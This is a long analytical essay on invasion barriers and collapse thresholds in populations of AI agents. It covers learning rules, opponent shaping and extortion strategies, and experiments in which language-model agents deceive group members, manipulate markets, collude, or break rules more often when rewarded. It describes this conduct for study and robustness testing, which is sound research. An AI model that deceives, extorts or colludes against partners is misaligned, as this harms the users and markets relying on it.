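Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the barrier, so repeating the matches with the larger payoffs is an easy way to check an estimate. If the second set of matches gives a different barrier, the agents are responding to the size of the numbers in their instructions, and the estimate applies only to stakes like those in the test.

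Larger stakes can also change the outcome even when the agents' behaviour and the barrier stay the same. In the simulation with 512 users, raising the selection pressure from 1 to 4 has the same effect on copying as making every payoff four times as large. In Willis and colleagues' tests over that range, stronger selection generally left fewer public-spirited users. At the lowest setting they tried, 0.25, users copied worse-performing peers almost as often as better ones.

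Language models don't always respond to a change in the game as the theory predicts. Shortening the repeated prisoner's dilemma should make cooperation harder to sustain. In *CoopEval*'s version, tit for tat's barrier drops from 75% to 57% when the chance of another round falls from 80% to 70%. But the six models' average payoff rose from 1.77 to 1.86, so they cooperated at least as much in the shorter game. In games with reputation, Tewolde and colleagues found that models cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what they expected.

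A formula can't reliably adjust a measured barrier for new conditions. If a marketplace raises its typical transaction from $10 to $10,000, or starts matching agents for shorter contracts, its operator should rerun the matches with the new terms in the agents' instructions.

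## Does the barrier survive agents that learn during play?

The barrier formula assumes four fixed payoffs, but agents that learn during play can change their payoffs. A cooperator that has just met a hare hunter may hunt hare in the next round, which raises its payoff against that partner from 0 to 3. Language-model agents can adapt this way within a single conversation, without retraining.

One way to repair the formula is to treat an agent's whole learning rule as its strategy. A learning rule is a procedure for changing behaviour in response to what happens during play. Two agents play a match of several rounds, each following its own rule, and their average payoffs per round go into the table. If agents forget what they learned after each match, these averages are fixed even though behaviour changes within a match, so the formula works as before. But the barrier then depends on the length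 of the matches and on which learning rules the agents can have.

### Ten rounds of the stag hunt

Suppose a match lasts ten rounds. Residents hunt stag until a partner hunts hare, and then hunt hare for the rest of the match. A resident that meets a deviant that always hunts hare gets 0 in the first round and 3 in each of the other nine, an average of 2.7. So *a* = 4, *b* = 2.7, *c* = 3 and *d* = 3, and the barrier is 1/1.3, or 77%. If residents never stopped hunting stag, the barrier would be 25%, as in a single round.

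Longer matches raise the barrier further, because the one bad round matters less. With *T* rounds the barrier is *T*/(*T* + 3), which is 40% for two rounds and 97% for a hundred.

A deviant can get around this by hunting stag until the last round and only then switching to hare, when residents have no round left in which to respond. It averages 3.9 against residents and against its own kind, while a resident that meets it averages 3.6. The deviant therefore does 0.1 worse than a resident against residents and 0.3 better against deviants, which puts the barrier back at 25%. Longer matches don't raise the barrier, because they shrink both gaps in the same proportion, but they do reduce the resident's average loss per round. Over ten rounds, a resident loses 0.4 per round to this deviant, compared with 1.3 to one that always hunts hare.

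Deviants can also learn to recognise each other. Suppose they open with hare, then hunt stag only with partners that opened the same way. They average 3.9 among themselves and 3 against residents. These are the barriers for ten rounds:

| Deviant | Cooperators never stop | Cooperators stop after one let-down |
|---|---|---|
| **Always hunts hare** | 25% | 77% |
| **Hunts hare only in the last round** | 25% | 25% |
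| **Opens with hare, then cooperates with its own kind** | 20% | 45% |

Learning can therefore help either side. Cooperators that learn do much better against simple deviants, but deviants that learn can push the barrier below its one-round value if the cooperators don't respond. The population may also drift unnoticed from the right-hand column to the left-hand one, just as tit-for-tat players can drift towards unconditional cooperation.

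### When deviants win converts

Cooperators may also learn the wrong lesson and start to behave like the deviants. Suppose each deviant leads *r* cooperators to copy it before low payoffs have had time to reduce its numbers. A deviant share of *s* then grows to *s*(1 + *r*), and cooperation keeps its lead only if this total is below the barrier. So

tolerated share = barrier / (1 + *r*)

If *r* is 1.5, the 25% barrier in the stag hunt protects cooperation against an initial share of only 10% misaligned agents. In a marketplace with 10,000 agents, that is 1,000 instead of 2,500.

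*r* has to include the converts' own converts. If each deviant directly converts 0.6 cooperators on average, each of those converts another 0.6, and so on, the total is 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + …, which comes to 1.5. If each agent directly converts one other, the sum has no limit, and even a tiny share of deviants can spread until few cooperators are left.

It is also risky to measure *r* when deviants are rare and assume it stays the same. In the earlier model of agents that copy one another in proportion to payoff, committed hare hunters making up 1% of the population sustained nearly four imitators each. From that figure, the formula gives a tolerated share of about 5%, but cooperation collapsed at 1.8% because each committed agent had more imitators as hare hunting became more common.

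Agents can also help deviants without copying them. *Learning, evolution and population dynamics* (Jost and Li, 2018) studies a market in which a buyer and a seller each name a price between 0 and 50. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's demand, the seller gets what it demanded and the buyer keeps 50 minus its offer. Otherwise both get nothing.

Suppose everyone trades at 25 and a few tough sellers start to demand 26. As long as buyers stick to 25, tough sellers earn nothing, so ordinary sellers have a barrier of 100% against them. But a buyer that refuses to pay 26 loses a deal worth 25 whenever it meets a tough seller, while offering 26 to everybody costs it only 1 extra per deal. By Jost and Li's calculation, a buyer that expects to meet one tough seller should give in if it makes fewer than 25 trades, so giving in is more profitable once more than 4% of sellers are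 tough. After that, tough sellers get 26 per deal and the others still get 25. The 100% barrier came from a payoff table in which buyers don't adapt.

### Can a learning rule be evolutionarily stable?

Biologists began studying the stability of learned behaviour around 1980. In *Learning the ESS*, a chapter of his 1982 book, Maynard Smith describes an experiment on pairs of pigs in a box with a lever at one end and a food dispenser at the other. In the pairs that settled into a routine, the dominant pig pressed the lever and then ran to the food, while the subordinate pig waited at the dispenser. Neither had a reason to change, because the subordinate got food by waiting and the dominant got food by pressing, as long as some was left when it arrived. The pigs reached this stable pattern by learning, whereas the usual theory assumes that behaviour is inherited.

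In 1981, the biologist Calvin Harley argued that an evolutionarily stable learning rule must lead animals to the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) of whatever game they are playing. *On learning dynamics underlying the evolution of learning rules* (Dridi and Lehmann, 2014) describes the rule associated with Harley's work. An animal chooses each action with a probability equal to that action's share of its past payoffs, with older payoffs counting for less. If hunting stag has earned it 8 so far and hunting hare 3, it hunts stag with about 73% probability.

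McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024) argue in *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* that Harley was wrong to treat the behaviour of others as a fixed average. In a small group that stays together, an agent's actions affect what the others learn, and so affect its own later payoffs. If Harley had been right, we could calculate the barrier for the ESS without considering how agents reach it.

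They give an example with five players, who could be programs choosing between two servers. Each program earns one point for every other program on the other server. If all five choose at random, each averages 2. If one is replaced by a program that always uses server B, the other four learn to use B less, until both servers give them the same average score. This happens when each uses B a third of the time. The four still average 2, but the program that always uses B averages 2.67. The learning rule therefore has no barrier against an agent that doesn't learn at all. If groups form at random, such agents would spread until they made up about 40% of the population, when too many of them would be sharing server B to keep their advantage.

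McNamara, Houston and Leimar (2021), in *Learning, exploitation and bias in games*, found the same weakness in the hawk-dove game. In simulated groups of ten whose members learned from their true payoffs, an agent that overvalued the prize relative to the harm from losing a fight did better than the rest. It played hawk even when dove would have given a higher immediate payoff, and the others learned to play dove. In the simulations, the payoff difference between the two actions shrank as groups grew, and evolution produced substantial overvaluation mainly in small groups. Harley's assumption is therefore more reasonable for a large market than for a team of ten.

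### Why a perfect learner invites teaching

Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, proves a more general result about uncoupled rules, which use an agent's own payoffs and its partner's actions but not the partner's payoffs. Some uncoupled rules lead to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing its action alone, in every game with finitely many actions. Schipper shows that none of these rules can be evolutionarily stable.

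The proof uses a small game that can be read as competition between two firms. Each cell gives Firm 1's payoff first:

| | Firm 2 produces little | Firm 2 produces a medium amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 produces a medium amount** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| **Firm 1 produces a lot** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Firm 1 always earns more by producing a medium amount, and Firm 2's best reply is then a medium amount too, so the only equilibrium gives each firm 13. But suppose Firm 1 produces a lot in every round. Firm 2 can't see Firm 1's payoffs, so it can't tell whether Firm 1 is sacrificing profit or has low costs that make a high output its best choice. If Firm 1 did have low costs, Firm 2 would produce little in equilibrium. Since Firm 2's rule reaches equilibrium in every game, it must settle on producing little here too, and Firm 1 gets 15.

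The rule therefore earns 13 against itself, and a "teacher" that refuses to follow it earns 15. In the payoff table, *a* is smaller than *c*, so there is no barrier. Schipper shows that, averaged over all two-player games with a suitable equilibrium, a teacher always does better against such a learner than another learner would. In an experiment that Schipper describes, people played against a computer that always made the best reply to its opponent's last move, and one worked out a repeating cycle of four outputs that earned more than any constant output could.

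The stag hunt is an exception, because both hunters get their highest payoff, 4, from the same outcome, so teaching can't get either of them more. Schipper proves that in games like this there is an uncoupled rule that reaches equilibrium and that nobody gains by abandoning. But the guarantee no longer holds if the same rule must also handle a wider range of games, and an agent on a marketplace would probably have to haggle over prices as well as work with partners. The exception also assumes that every agent wants the stag, so it doesn't cover a misaligned agent that profits from its partner's failure.

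### How fast learning rules are replaced

Even if no learning rule is safe from every other, it matters which ones do well against each other, and over what period. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) compares two learning rules. At each step, a learner considers a small random change to its strategy. A selfish learner accepts the change if its own payoff rises. A fairness-mediated team learner usually accepts changes that bring the two players' payoffs closer together when they are far apart, and changes that raise their total when they are nearly equal.

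In the repeated game where an agent can give up 1 point to give its partner 2, only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners ended up cooperating. Most pairs cooperated if just one member was a team learner. When both defect, their payoffs are equal, so the team learner occasionally tries cooperating to raise the total. This loses it a little, but it can make its cooperation depend on what its partner does. The selfish learner starts cooperating too once that earns it more than defecting.

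McAvoy and colleagues then put the two rules into a payoff table and ran the replicator dynamics. The result depended on how many learning steps the agents had before someone compared their earnings:

| Learning steps before comparison | Barrier protecting selfish learning |
|---|---|
| **Fewer than about 20** | 100% |
| **About 20 to 60** | somewhere between 0 and 100% |
| **More than about 60** | none |

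With enough steps, team learners took over even when they started as one in a thousand of the population. Selfish learning therefore persists if learning rules change about as fast as strategies do, but team learning replaces it if the rules change more slowly. This held in every version of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt that McAvoy and colleagues tried. The exceptions were games in which selfish learners already tend to reach the highest total payoff, even if they share it unfairly.

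For AI agents, the number of steps depends on how long users try an assistant before deciding whether to keep it. Users who switch after a handful of deals would favour selfish learners, while users who judge assistants on a year's results might favour team learners. Short trials could therefore give a barrier that protects the wrong rule. But these results compare only two rules, so they don't give a uniform barrier for team learning. When McAvoy and colleagues removed fairness from the learner's objective, so that it maximised only the total payoff, selfish partners exploited it.

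Selection can also change how carefully agents learn. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, studied pairs of agents that choose by the logit rule. Each agent has its own sensitivity, β, and a higher β means less noise. If the payoffs are those of the running stag hunt and both agents have the same β, their formula gives these relative frequencies:

both stag : one of each (either way round) : both hare = e^β : 2 : e^(3β)

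At β = 1, the pair hunts stag together 11% of the time and hare together 81% of the time. More sensitive pairs hunt stag together even less. This happens without any deviants, because a pair hunting hare is less likely to switch to stag than a pair hunting stag is to switch to hare.

Couto and colleagues also let β evolve. In some stag hunts where hare is the safer choice, the population split into agents that chose almost at random and agents that chose the best reply almost every time. Payoffs eventually rose after the split. Such a population has no single resident rule, so it isn't clear what an invasion barrier would protect.

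### Steering how others learn

A misaligned agent could use the same weakness deliberately. In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its actions partly for their effect on what others learn. In Skyrms's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Suppose a shaper cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and always defects after its partner defects. In a long match, a partner that always cooperates averages 2.2, and one that always defects averages 2. A partner that learns from its own payoffs will therefore learn to cooperate, and the shaper will average 3.4, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. In 2012, the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies, which they called extortionate.

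Residents that learn and cooperate with each other have no barrier against a shaper, because they earn 3 among themselves while the shaper earns 3.4 against them. Two shapers defect against each other and get 2 each. The table's payoffs imply that shapers spread until they make up two-thirds of the population, which lowers everyone's average payoff from 3 to 2.47. But if residents refuse to cooperate with a partner that cooperates less than they do, the shaper gets only 2 from them and the barrier is 100%. A resident that refuses earns 0.2 less per round against each shaper it meets.

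People seem to refuse to give in to extortion. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer, without knowing that it was one. The computer used either a generous or an extortionate strategy, and in both cases people would have earned the most by always cooperating. They cooperated about 31% of the time at the start. By the end, they cooperated 85% of the time against the generous strategy but only 33% of the time against the extortionate one.

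### From LOLA to language models

The first well-known shaping method for AI was Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts its behaviour *y* in the direction that raises its own payoff *V*₂(*x*, *y*), as though its partner's behaviour *x* were fixed. A LOLA agent expects this adjustment and chooses *x* to raise its own payoff after the partner has learned:

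*V*₁(*x*, *y* + α ∂*V*₂/∂*y*)

where α is the size of the partner's learning step. When both players used LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they could arrive at tit for tat. But a LOLA agent has to know its partner's learning rule, and it looks only one step ahead. Later methods, such as Model-Free Opponent Shaping in 2022, replaced the formula with trial and error over many of the partner's updates.

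Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, brought the idea to language models. They trained pairs of agents based on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. One agent, the learner, updated after every 20 rounds to increase its own payoff. The other, the shaper, updated only after the learner had been through five such episodes, so its training rewarded actions that moved the learner in a profitable direction. The shaper knew nothing about the learner's inner workings and saw only the last moves and a count of earlier outcomes. These were the average payoffs per round after training:

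| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner paired with the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, with a bonus to the shaper for mutual cooperation** | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |
| **Stag hunt** | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In all three games, the shaper earns more than ordinary learners earn from each other, so ordinary learning has no barrier against shaping. The shaper leaves the learner much worse off in the plain prisoner's dilemma but triples its payoff in the stag hunt, where nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners had settled on hare. In either case, the shaper teaches the learner to cooperate. It then cooperates too if mutual cooperation is its own best outcome, but defects if it gains more by defecting against a cooperator.

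The learner earned slightly less when it started out more cooperative. It ended up with 0.01 per round when it began by cooperating about 75% of the time, compared with 0.07 when it began at 25%. The experiment was a hard test for the learner because it trained only against the shaper. On a marketplace it would also learn from other partners, which should weaken the shaper's influence. The agents could also only name a move, and Garcia Segura and colleagues note that language might change the results by letting agents negotiate or signal their intentions.

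### When shapers meet each other

Agents that all try to extort one another can end up cooperating. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models (networks that predict the next item in a series) to play the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds at a time. Each agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The learning agents were not told which kind of partner they faced, and they ended up cooperating with each other.

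Weis and colleagues broke the process into steps to see why. Agents that trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify their partner's type and adapt to it within a match. This made them easy to extort, and new agents that trained against them learned to extort them. When two of these extorting agents trained together, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both learned to cooperate.

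Agents learned to cooperate when half of all matches were against fixed strategies that weren't trying to cooperate, but ended up defecting when they trained only with other learners. Agents that were told who their partner was also defected. In both cases, the agents defected because they had no need to adapt during a match. This effect of the fixed strategies couldn't be inferred from an invasion barrier. However, the fixed strategies couldn't spread because nobody copied them, so the result is more informative about how to train cooperative agents than about how many deviants they can withstand once deployed.

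Shaping also works in larger groups. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, a method that adds a term to an agent's training signal for each of the other agents. The term multiplies how much better than expected the agent has recently done by how much its current action helps the other agent. The agent gets extra reward for helping others when it has been doing better than expected, and for hurting them when it has been doing worse. The designers build this form of reciprocity into the training instead of waiting for it to evolve.

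Most shaping methods need private information about the partner, such as its parameters, payoffs or learning rule. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network that doesn't need this information once training is over. It sets how an agent changes its behaviour after each match, using only the agent's own payoffs and its record of what happened. Training put 40% of the weight on play against copies of the agent, 40% on ordinary learners, and the rest on agents that nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected. The resulting rule had the highest average score in a tournament of five games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, against rivals that could sometimes see their opponents' policies. It also had the highest average score when each method played against copies of itself.

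A good estimate of a barrier requires a search for the worst deviant. Lee and colleagues didn't calculate any barriers, but they came close to this search by training a rule against both other agents and its own copies. In each of six rounds, they also trained new opponents to exploit the current rule, added those opponents to the training pool and trained the rule again. A developer could do the same with a cooperative agent and measure its barrier against the exploiters from each round.

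### Which bounds survive

Shaping works by changing what the other agent does in later matches. If residents follow a fixed rule and start every match afresh, there is nothing to change, and a barrier can hold even against a deviant that learns. Take the residents that stop hunting stag after one let-down, but suppose that nobody knows when a match will end. After each round there is a 90% chance of another, so at any point an agent can expect ten more rounds, including the current one. The following is then true of any deviant from the moment it first hunts hare:

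- It loses at least 1 in each remaining round with a resident, compared with hunting stag together, or at least 10 in total.
- The resident loses 4 in that round and 1 in each of the nine expected after it, or 13 in total.
- When two such deviants meet, each loses at least 1 on average, since at least one of them hunts hare.

The first gap in the barrier formula is therefore at least 10 and the second at most 12, so the barrier is at least 10/22, or 45%. This bound holds for every deviant that would ever be first to hunt hare, however it learns. If the agents know which round is the last, the deviant can wait until one round is left. The same reasoning then gives a minimum of only 25%, so hiding the end of a match nearly doubles the guaranteed barrier.

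The guarantee assumes that no agent hunts hare by accident. If each move has a 1% chance of error, cooperation breaks down in about 18% of ten-round matches between two residents. The guarantee also assumes that the residents keep their rule, so a developer must stop them from drifting towards unconditional cooperation between updates.

If agents change partners every round and can't recognise each other, the one-round barrier of 25% survives for a different reason. A single deviant in a market of a million has almost no effect on what other agents learn, and agents that choose the best reply to the population keep hunting stag until 25% of its members hunt hare. But this depends on deviants acting separately. Jost and Li note that if all sellers could coordinate, they could demand the full 50 and buyers would have to accept it. Thousands of copies of one model that make the same demand are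 in effect coordinated, even if they never communicate.

If deviants convert other agents, the barrier divided by 1 + *r* is a safe limit only if *r* is the highest value it takes at any deviant share below the barrier. Measuring *r* only at a deviant share of 1% isn't enough to find that value.

These limits don't cover agents that keep the same partners and keep adjusting to their own payoffs between matches. A single shaper can do better than such learners from the start, so their barrier may be zero even if it measured 77% in tests against fixed deviants. An operator who wants to rely on a measured barrier should hold the agents' learning rule fixed between tests, or repeat the tests with a trained shaper among the deviants and matches as long as those in actual use.

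## What share of harmful agents has broken groups of AI agents in experiments?

In several recent experiments, researchers put harmful or unreliable agents into a group of AI agents and recorded the effect on the whole group. The results can be expressed as a collapse share, the share of harmful agents at which a group fails, by a stated measure of harm, in half of the runs. These shares range from under 1% to over 80%.

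### A market with a few manipulators

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a financial market in which 100 to 2,000 agents traded and messaged one another for 30 days. Each ordinary agent had one of five styles, such as risk-averse or trend-following. The harmful agents ran a pump-and-dump scheme. They bought a thinly traded asset, spent ten days promoting it over the social network, and sold it once ordinary agents had bought in.

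Most of these agents followed fixed rules. Language models controlled at most five agents in the smallest market and ten in the largest, and removing them all made little difference. The results therefore mainly describe how rumours and trades spread among simple programs.

A market collapsed if its severity score reached 1 on any day:

severity = the smaller of (message spread / 0.55) and (the larger of price distortion / 0.21 and liquidity stress / 0.85)

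Liquidity stress is a measure of how hard it has become to trade. The harmful messages had to spread widely and, on the same day, either prices had to be badly distorted or trading had to be difficult. Zhang and colleagues chose the three cutoffs for the simulation and don't offer them as limits for real markets. With twelve runs at each share of harmful agents, they found:

| Agents in the market | Collapse share | Harmful agents at that share |
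|---|---|---|
| **100** | 4.7% | 5 |
| **200** | 3.6% | 7 |
| **300** | 3.7% | 11 |
| **500** | 3.4% | 17 |
| **1,000** | 3.0% | 30 |
| **2,000** | 2.2% | 44 |

Larger markets collapsed at a smaller share of harmful agents, although the number needed was higher. On the fitted trend, doubling the size of the market multiplies that number by about 1.7. Separate runs with a fixed number of harmful agents suggest why. Below the point of collapse, doubling the size of the market cut severity by about 46%, but doubling the number of harmful agents more than tripled severity. Less than twice as many harmful agents are therefore enough to offset a doubling of the market.

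The figures for the two largest markets are the least certain. In each, the collapse share is the highest share tested, and six of the twelve runs at that share collapsed, which is compatible with a true probability of collapse anywhere from about 21% to 79%. When Zhang and colleagues raised all three cutoffs by 10%, neither market reached a 50% collapse rate at any share they tested. Extending the trend to a million agents gives a collapse share of about 0.6%, or 0.9% without the largest market, but a million agents is 500 times as many as in the largest market they simulated.

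Doubling the average number of connections roughly halved the collapse share, lowering it by 1.7 percentage points on average in markets of 300 and 1,000 agents. Making agents more conformist hardly changed it. Conformity mattered a great deal in the opinion experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, but every agent in those experiments could already see what all the others thought, whereas in the market a message first had to reach an agent. When harmful messages couldn't travel beyond their first recipients, the collapse rate stayed below 50% at every tested share.

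Three other kinds of manipulation gave very different results:

- Promoters with many followers, who sold what they were recommending, caused collapse at somewhere between 0.3% and 1% of agents.
- Traders who placed large fake orders and quickly cancelled them caused it at between 10% and 15%.
- Agents who traded with themselves to fake a busy market didn't cause it at any share up to 12%. The highest severity score in these runs was 0.083.

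Each scheme had its own definition of collapse, so these figures don't rank the schemes by how dangerous they are.

These thresholds all measure damage. Ordinary agents reacted to messages and prices, but none turned into manipulators, and payoffs didn't determine which type of agent became more common. An invasion barrier couldn't have predicted the results, because its formula doesn't include market size or the number of connections. Population size has the opposite effect in the theory of takeovers, where a larger population is safer as long as the share of deviants stays below the barrier.

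### Games in which everyone is needed

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), one harmful agent was enough to break a group of four playing a stag hunt. The four agents, each running on a different language model, played five rounds. In each round they all broadcast one word and then chose stag or hare. If all four hunted stag, each got 10. Otherwise, stag hunters got nothing. Hare hunters always got 3. The deceivers were scripted to announce "stag" and then hunt hare.

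Without a deceiver, all four agents hunted stag in 77% of rounds. With one, this was impossible under the rules, so the fall to zero reveals little about the models. The behaviour of the other agents is more informative. This is how often they hunted stag, over 20 trials of each kind:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No deceiver** | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
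| **One deceiver** | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| **Two deceivers** | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| **One that hunts hare half the time** | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

Nearly all the agents trusted the announcements in the first round, and most stopped hunting stag after seeing the result. The rest continued with almost no chance of success. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hares for good after the first betrayal and averaged 2.42 per round, while Qwen and Llama usually kept hunting stag and averaged 0.45. After four failed rounds, a Qwen agent reasoned that the cooperative messages "might indicate a growing trust among the players".

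The game has an invasion barrier of 33%. If groups of four form at random in a large population with a share *s* of hare hunters, a stag hunter expects 10(1 − *s*)³ and a hare hunter gets 3, and these payoffs are equal when *s* is 33%. One deceiver in a group of four makes up 25% of it, which is below the barrier, but the barrier compares average payoffs over many groups, including those without a hare hunter. At a population share of 25%, stag hunters would still expect 4.2, more than hare hunters get, even though 68% of the groups would contain a hare hunter and fail.

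El Mir and colleagues' success rate measures damage, while the round-by-round figures show how far agents switch to hunting hares. Agents could learn from earlier rounds within a trial, but they started each trial with an empty memory. The payoffs correctly predict that an agent stuck with a known hare hunter should hunt hares, but not that about a third of choices in the later rounds would still be stag.

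Groups could also fail without any deceiver. When El Mir and colleagues told agents that they could see only their two neighbours' messages, all four hunted stag in 5% of rounds. When the researchers hid the same messages without telling the agents, and left the number of players out of the instructions, the agents succeeded every time.

A group can tolerate many more deviants if it can succeed without every member's cooperation. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) uses a stag hunt that needs only three hunters out of five, and payoffs generally fell as the share of corrupted agents rose. If deviants always hunt hares and groups of five form at random, the deviant share at which half of the groups fail is 50% under this rule and 13% if all five hunters are needed.

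It also helps if agents can avoid a deviant without refusing to cooperate with everyone else. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), language-model agents gossiped and became less cooperative towards an agent that always defected. With most models, they also earned more than a pair of attackers who praised each other and spread lies about the rest. But *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) finds that communication made agents easier for free-riders to exploit when everyone shared the benefits of cooperation, whether or not they had contributed.

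### How much slack the other agents leave

The same unreliable agent can ruin one group and barely affect another. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games with five language models. Six players started with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, a catastrophe wiped out all savings with a known probability. Splitting the target equally would take 20 units from each player, or 2 per round.

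None of the models had instructions to do harm, but Qwen3-235B had a damaging habit. It usually paid 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. When the pool stood at 108, so that 2 more from each player would have completed it, Qwen paid nothing 92% of the time. Groups of six Qwen agents failed in all 60 games at the three risk levels that Huynh and colleagues also used for mixed groups. This is how often groups reached the target when Qwen had some of the seats and another model had the rest:

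| Other model | No Qwen | 1 Qwen | 2 Qwen | 3 Qwen | 4 Qwen | 5 Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 37% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 78% | 30% | 7% | 3% | 7% | 3% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 100% | 100% | 93% | 77% | 70% | 23% |
| **Grok 4.20** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 83% |

The collapse share is below one in six for Gemini and GPT, between four and five in six for Claude, and above five in six for Grok. Gemini agents almost always paid exactly 20, so one missing payment of 2 could make the group collapse. Claude agents paid about 21, which was enough to cover several missing payments. Grok agents paid far more than necessary, so they could cover for almost any number of harmful agents, but in all-Grok groups they kept only about 5 units each on average. Gemini agents kept 20 and Claude agents kept 19, so Claude's extra tolerance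 cost about one unit per agent.

Tests of single-model groups alone would not have shown this, because the Gemini, Claude and Grok groups succeeded every time at these risk levels.

### A barrier that moves while the damage stays the same

Huynh and colleagues also report what each model earned in every possible mixture, which is enough to calculate a barrier for Gemini agents against Qwen agents. The last two columns give their calculated chance that Qwen spreads from a single agent to an entire Gemini population when agents tend to copy higher earners. A type with no advantage would take over 17% of the time in a population of six and 3% of the time in a population of 30.

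| Risk of catastrophe if the target is missed | Barrier protecting Gemini | Qwen takes over, 6 agents | Qwen takes over, 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 9% | 60% | 12% |
| **50%** | 49% | 48% | almost never |
| **90%** | about 88% | 26% | almost never |

The 88% figure is a rough estimate. Once Qwen makes up more than 70% of the population, the two models' average payoffs differ by less than half a unit, and each average comes from only ten or twenty games.

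The barrier rises with the risk because Qwen agents cause their own groups to miss the target, and a group that misses it loses more on average when the risk is higher. But groups fail about equally often at every level of risk. If groups formed at random from a large population, half of them would fail once about 16% of agents were Qwen. The barrier is below this collapse share at a 10% risk, but at a 90% risk it is 88%, more than five times the collapse share. An operator who used 88% as a limit could end up with a population in which nearly every group failed.

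The barrier was better at predicting spread. It correctly predicts that Qwen would have trouble taking over a population of 30 when the risk was moderate or high. It is misleading for a population of six, which is a single group. Members of a group share the same outcome, so whoever contributes least earns most, even if the group fails.

The models learned little during play. Four of the five paid roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero, and four also paid when there was no risk and contributing could only cost them money. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified the more profitable strategy, but their answers hardly affected what they paid.

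The models' habits could still change with the prompt's wording. When Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average payment rose from 18 to 35 units and its groups reached the target. The collapse shares in the table are therefore specific to the prompt used as well as to the models tested.

### Collusion that spreads by imitation

The collusion experiments by Han and colleagues used groups of eight copies of the model Qwen3-8B, with no harmful agents planted among them. Each group played three rounds. When four colluders were enough for success, the original model initially colluded 76.8% of the time. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers lowered this to 57.1%, and training with rewards for refusing to collude lowered it to 35.7%.

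A single successful round of collusion could undo the training. After a successful first round, agents usually had a more than 75% chance of colluding in the second. When collusion needed four agents to succeed, even the most resistant version then colluded every time. In one group of that version, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to all eight.

A barrier could have predicted much of this. The 20% gain from a success also went to agents that had stayed out, so an agent gained by colluding only if its own choice was decisive. Treat staying out as the resident strategy and suppose that groups of eight form at random:

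| Colluders needed for success | Barrier against collusion | Collusion over three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 12.5% | rose |
| **4** | 46% | rose |
| **6** | 72% | fell |
| **8** | 91% | fell |

When four colluders are needed, the original model and the first trained version both started above the barrier, so in theory collusion should spread. The second trained version started below it, at 35.7%. But if each of eight agents colludes with that probability, four or more will do so about 31% of the time, giving those groups a successful example to imitate. A group can therefore cross the barrier by chance, as in the small teams that copy one another's strategies.

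The size of the reward had less effect than the number of colluders needed. When six colluders were needed, the original model's collusion grew only at the highest reward tested, which was a gain of 80% against a loss of 20%. By the same calculation, this reward lowers the barrier from 72% to 52%.

These experiments measure how agents switch behavior and how the new behavior spreads. The agents learned from the shared record of earlier rounds, without retraining. Agents also changed their behavior when they had no one to imitate. In a separate test, Han and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow rules and then gave it a higher payoff for breaking them. One version broke them in 18.8% of decisions in the first round and 45.3% in the sixth. A launch-time count of misaligned agents can therefore be out of date after a few rounds, even if no new agents arrive.

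### Changing what agents value

It isn't always clear in advance which agents are harmful. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a small community of GPT-4o-based agents that worked in shared factories and each needed about one unit of resources a day to survive. The agents could send messages, give resources away, spend resources to create a new resident, or attack a neighbour. A successful attack killed the victim and transferred its resources to the attacker.

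The researchers instructed some agents to hold or reject a value, such as benevolence, power or tradition. They varied the share of agents with this instruction from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points and did three runs at each share, each starting with 15 residents. They measured success by the average population during the run, relative to the starting population.

The clearest shifts came at different shares for different values. According to the paper's main text, there was an abrupt change at around 25% for agents that reject benevolence and around 75% for agents that value power. According to the appendix, the change for benevolence came at around 50%, and the score for power was already close to zero at that share. Five levels with three runs at each are too few to locate a threshold much more precisely. The exact thresholds also depend on the model, according to the paper.

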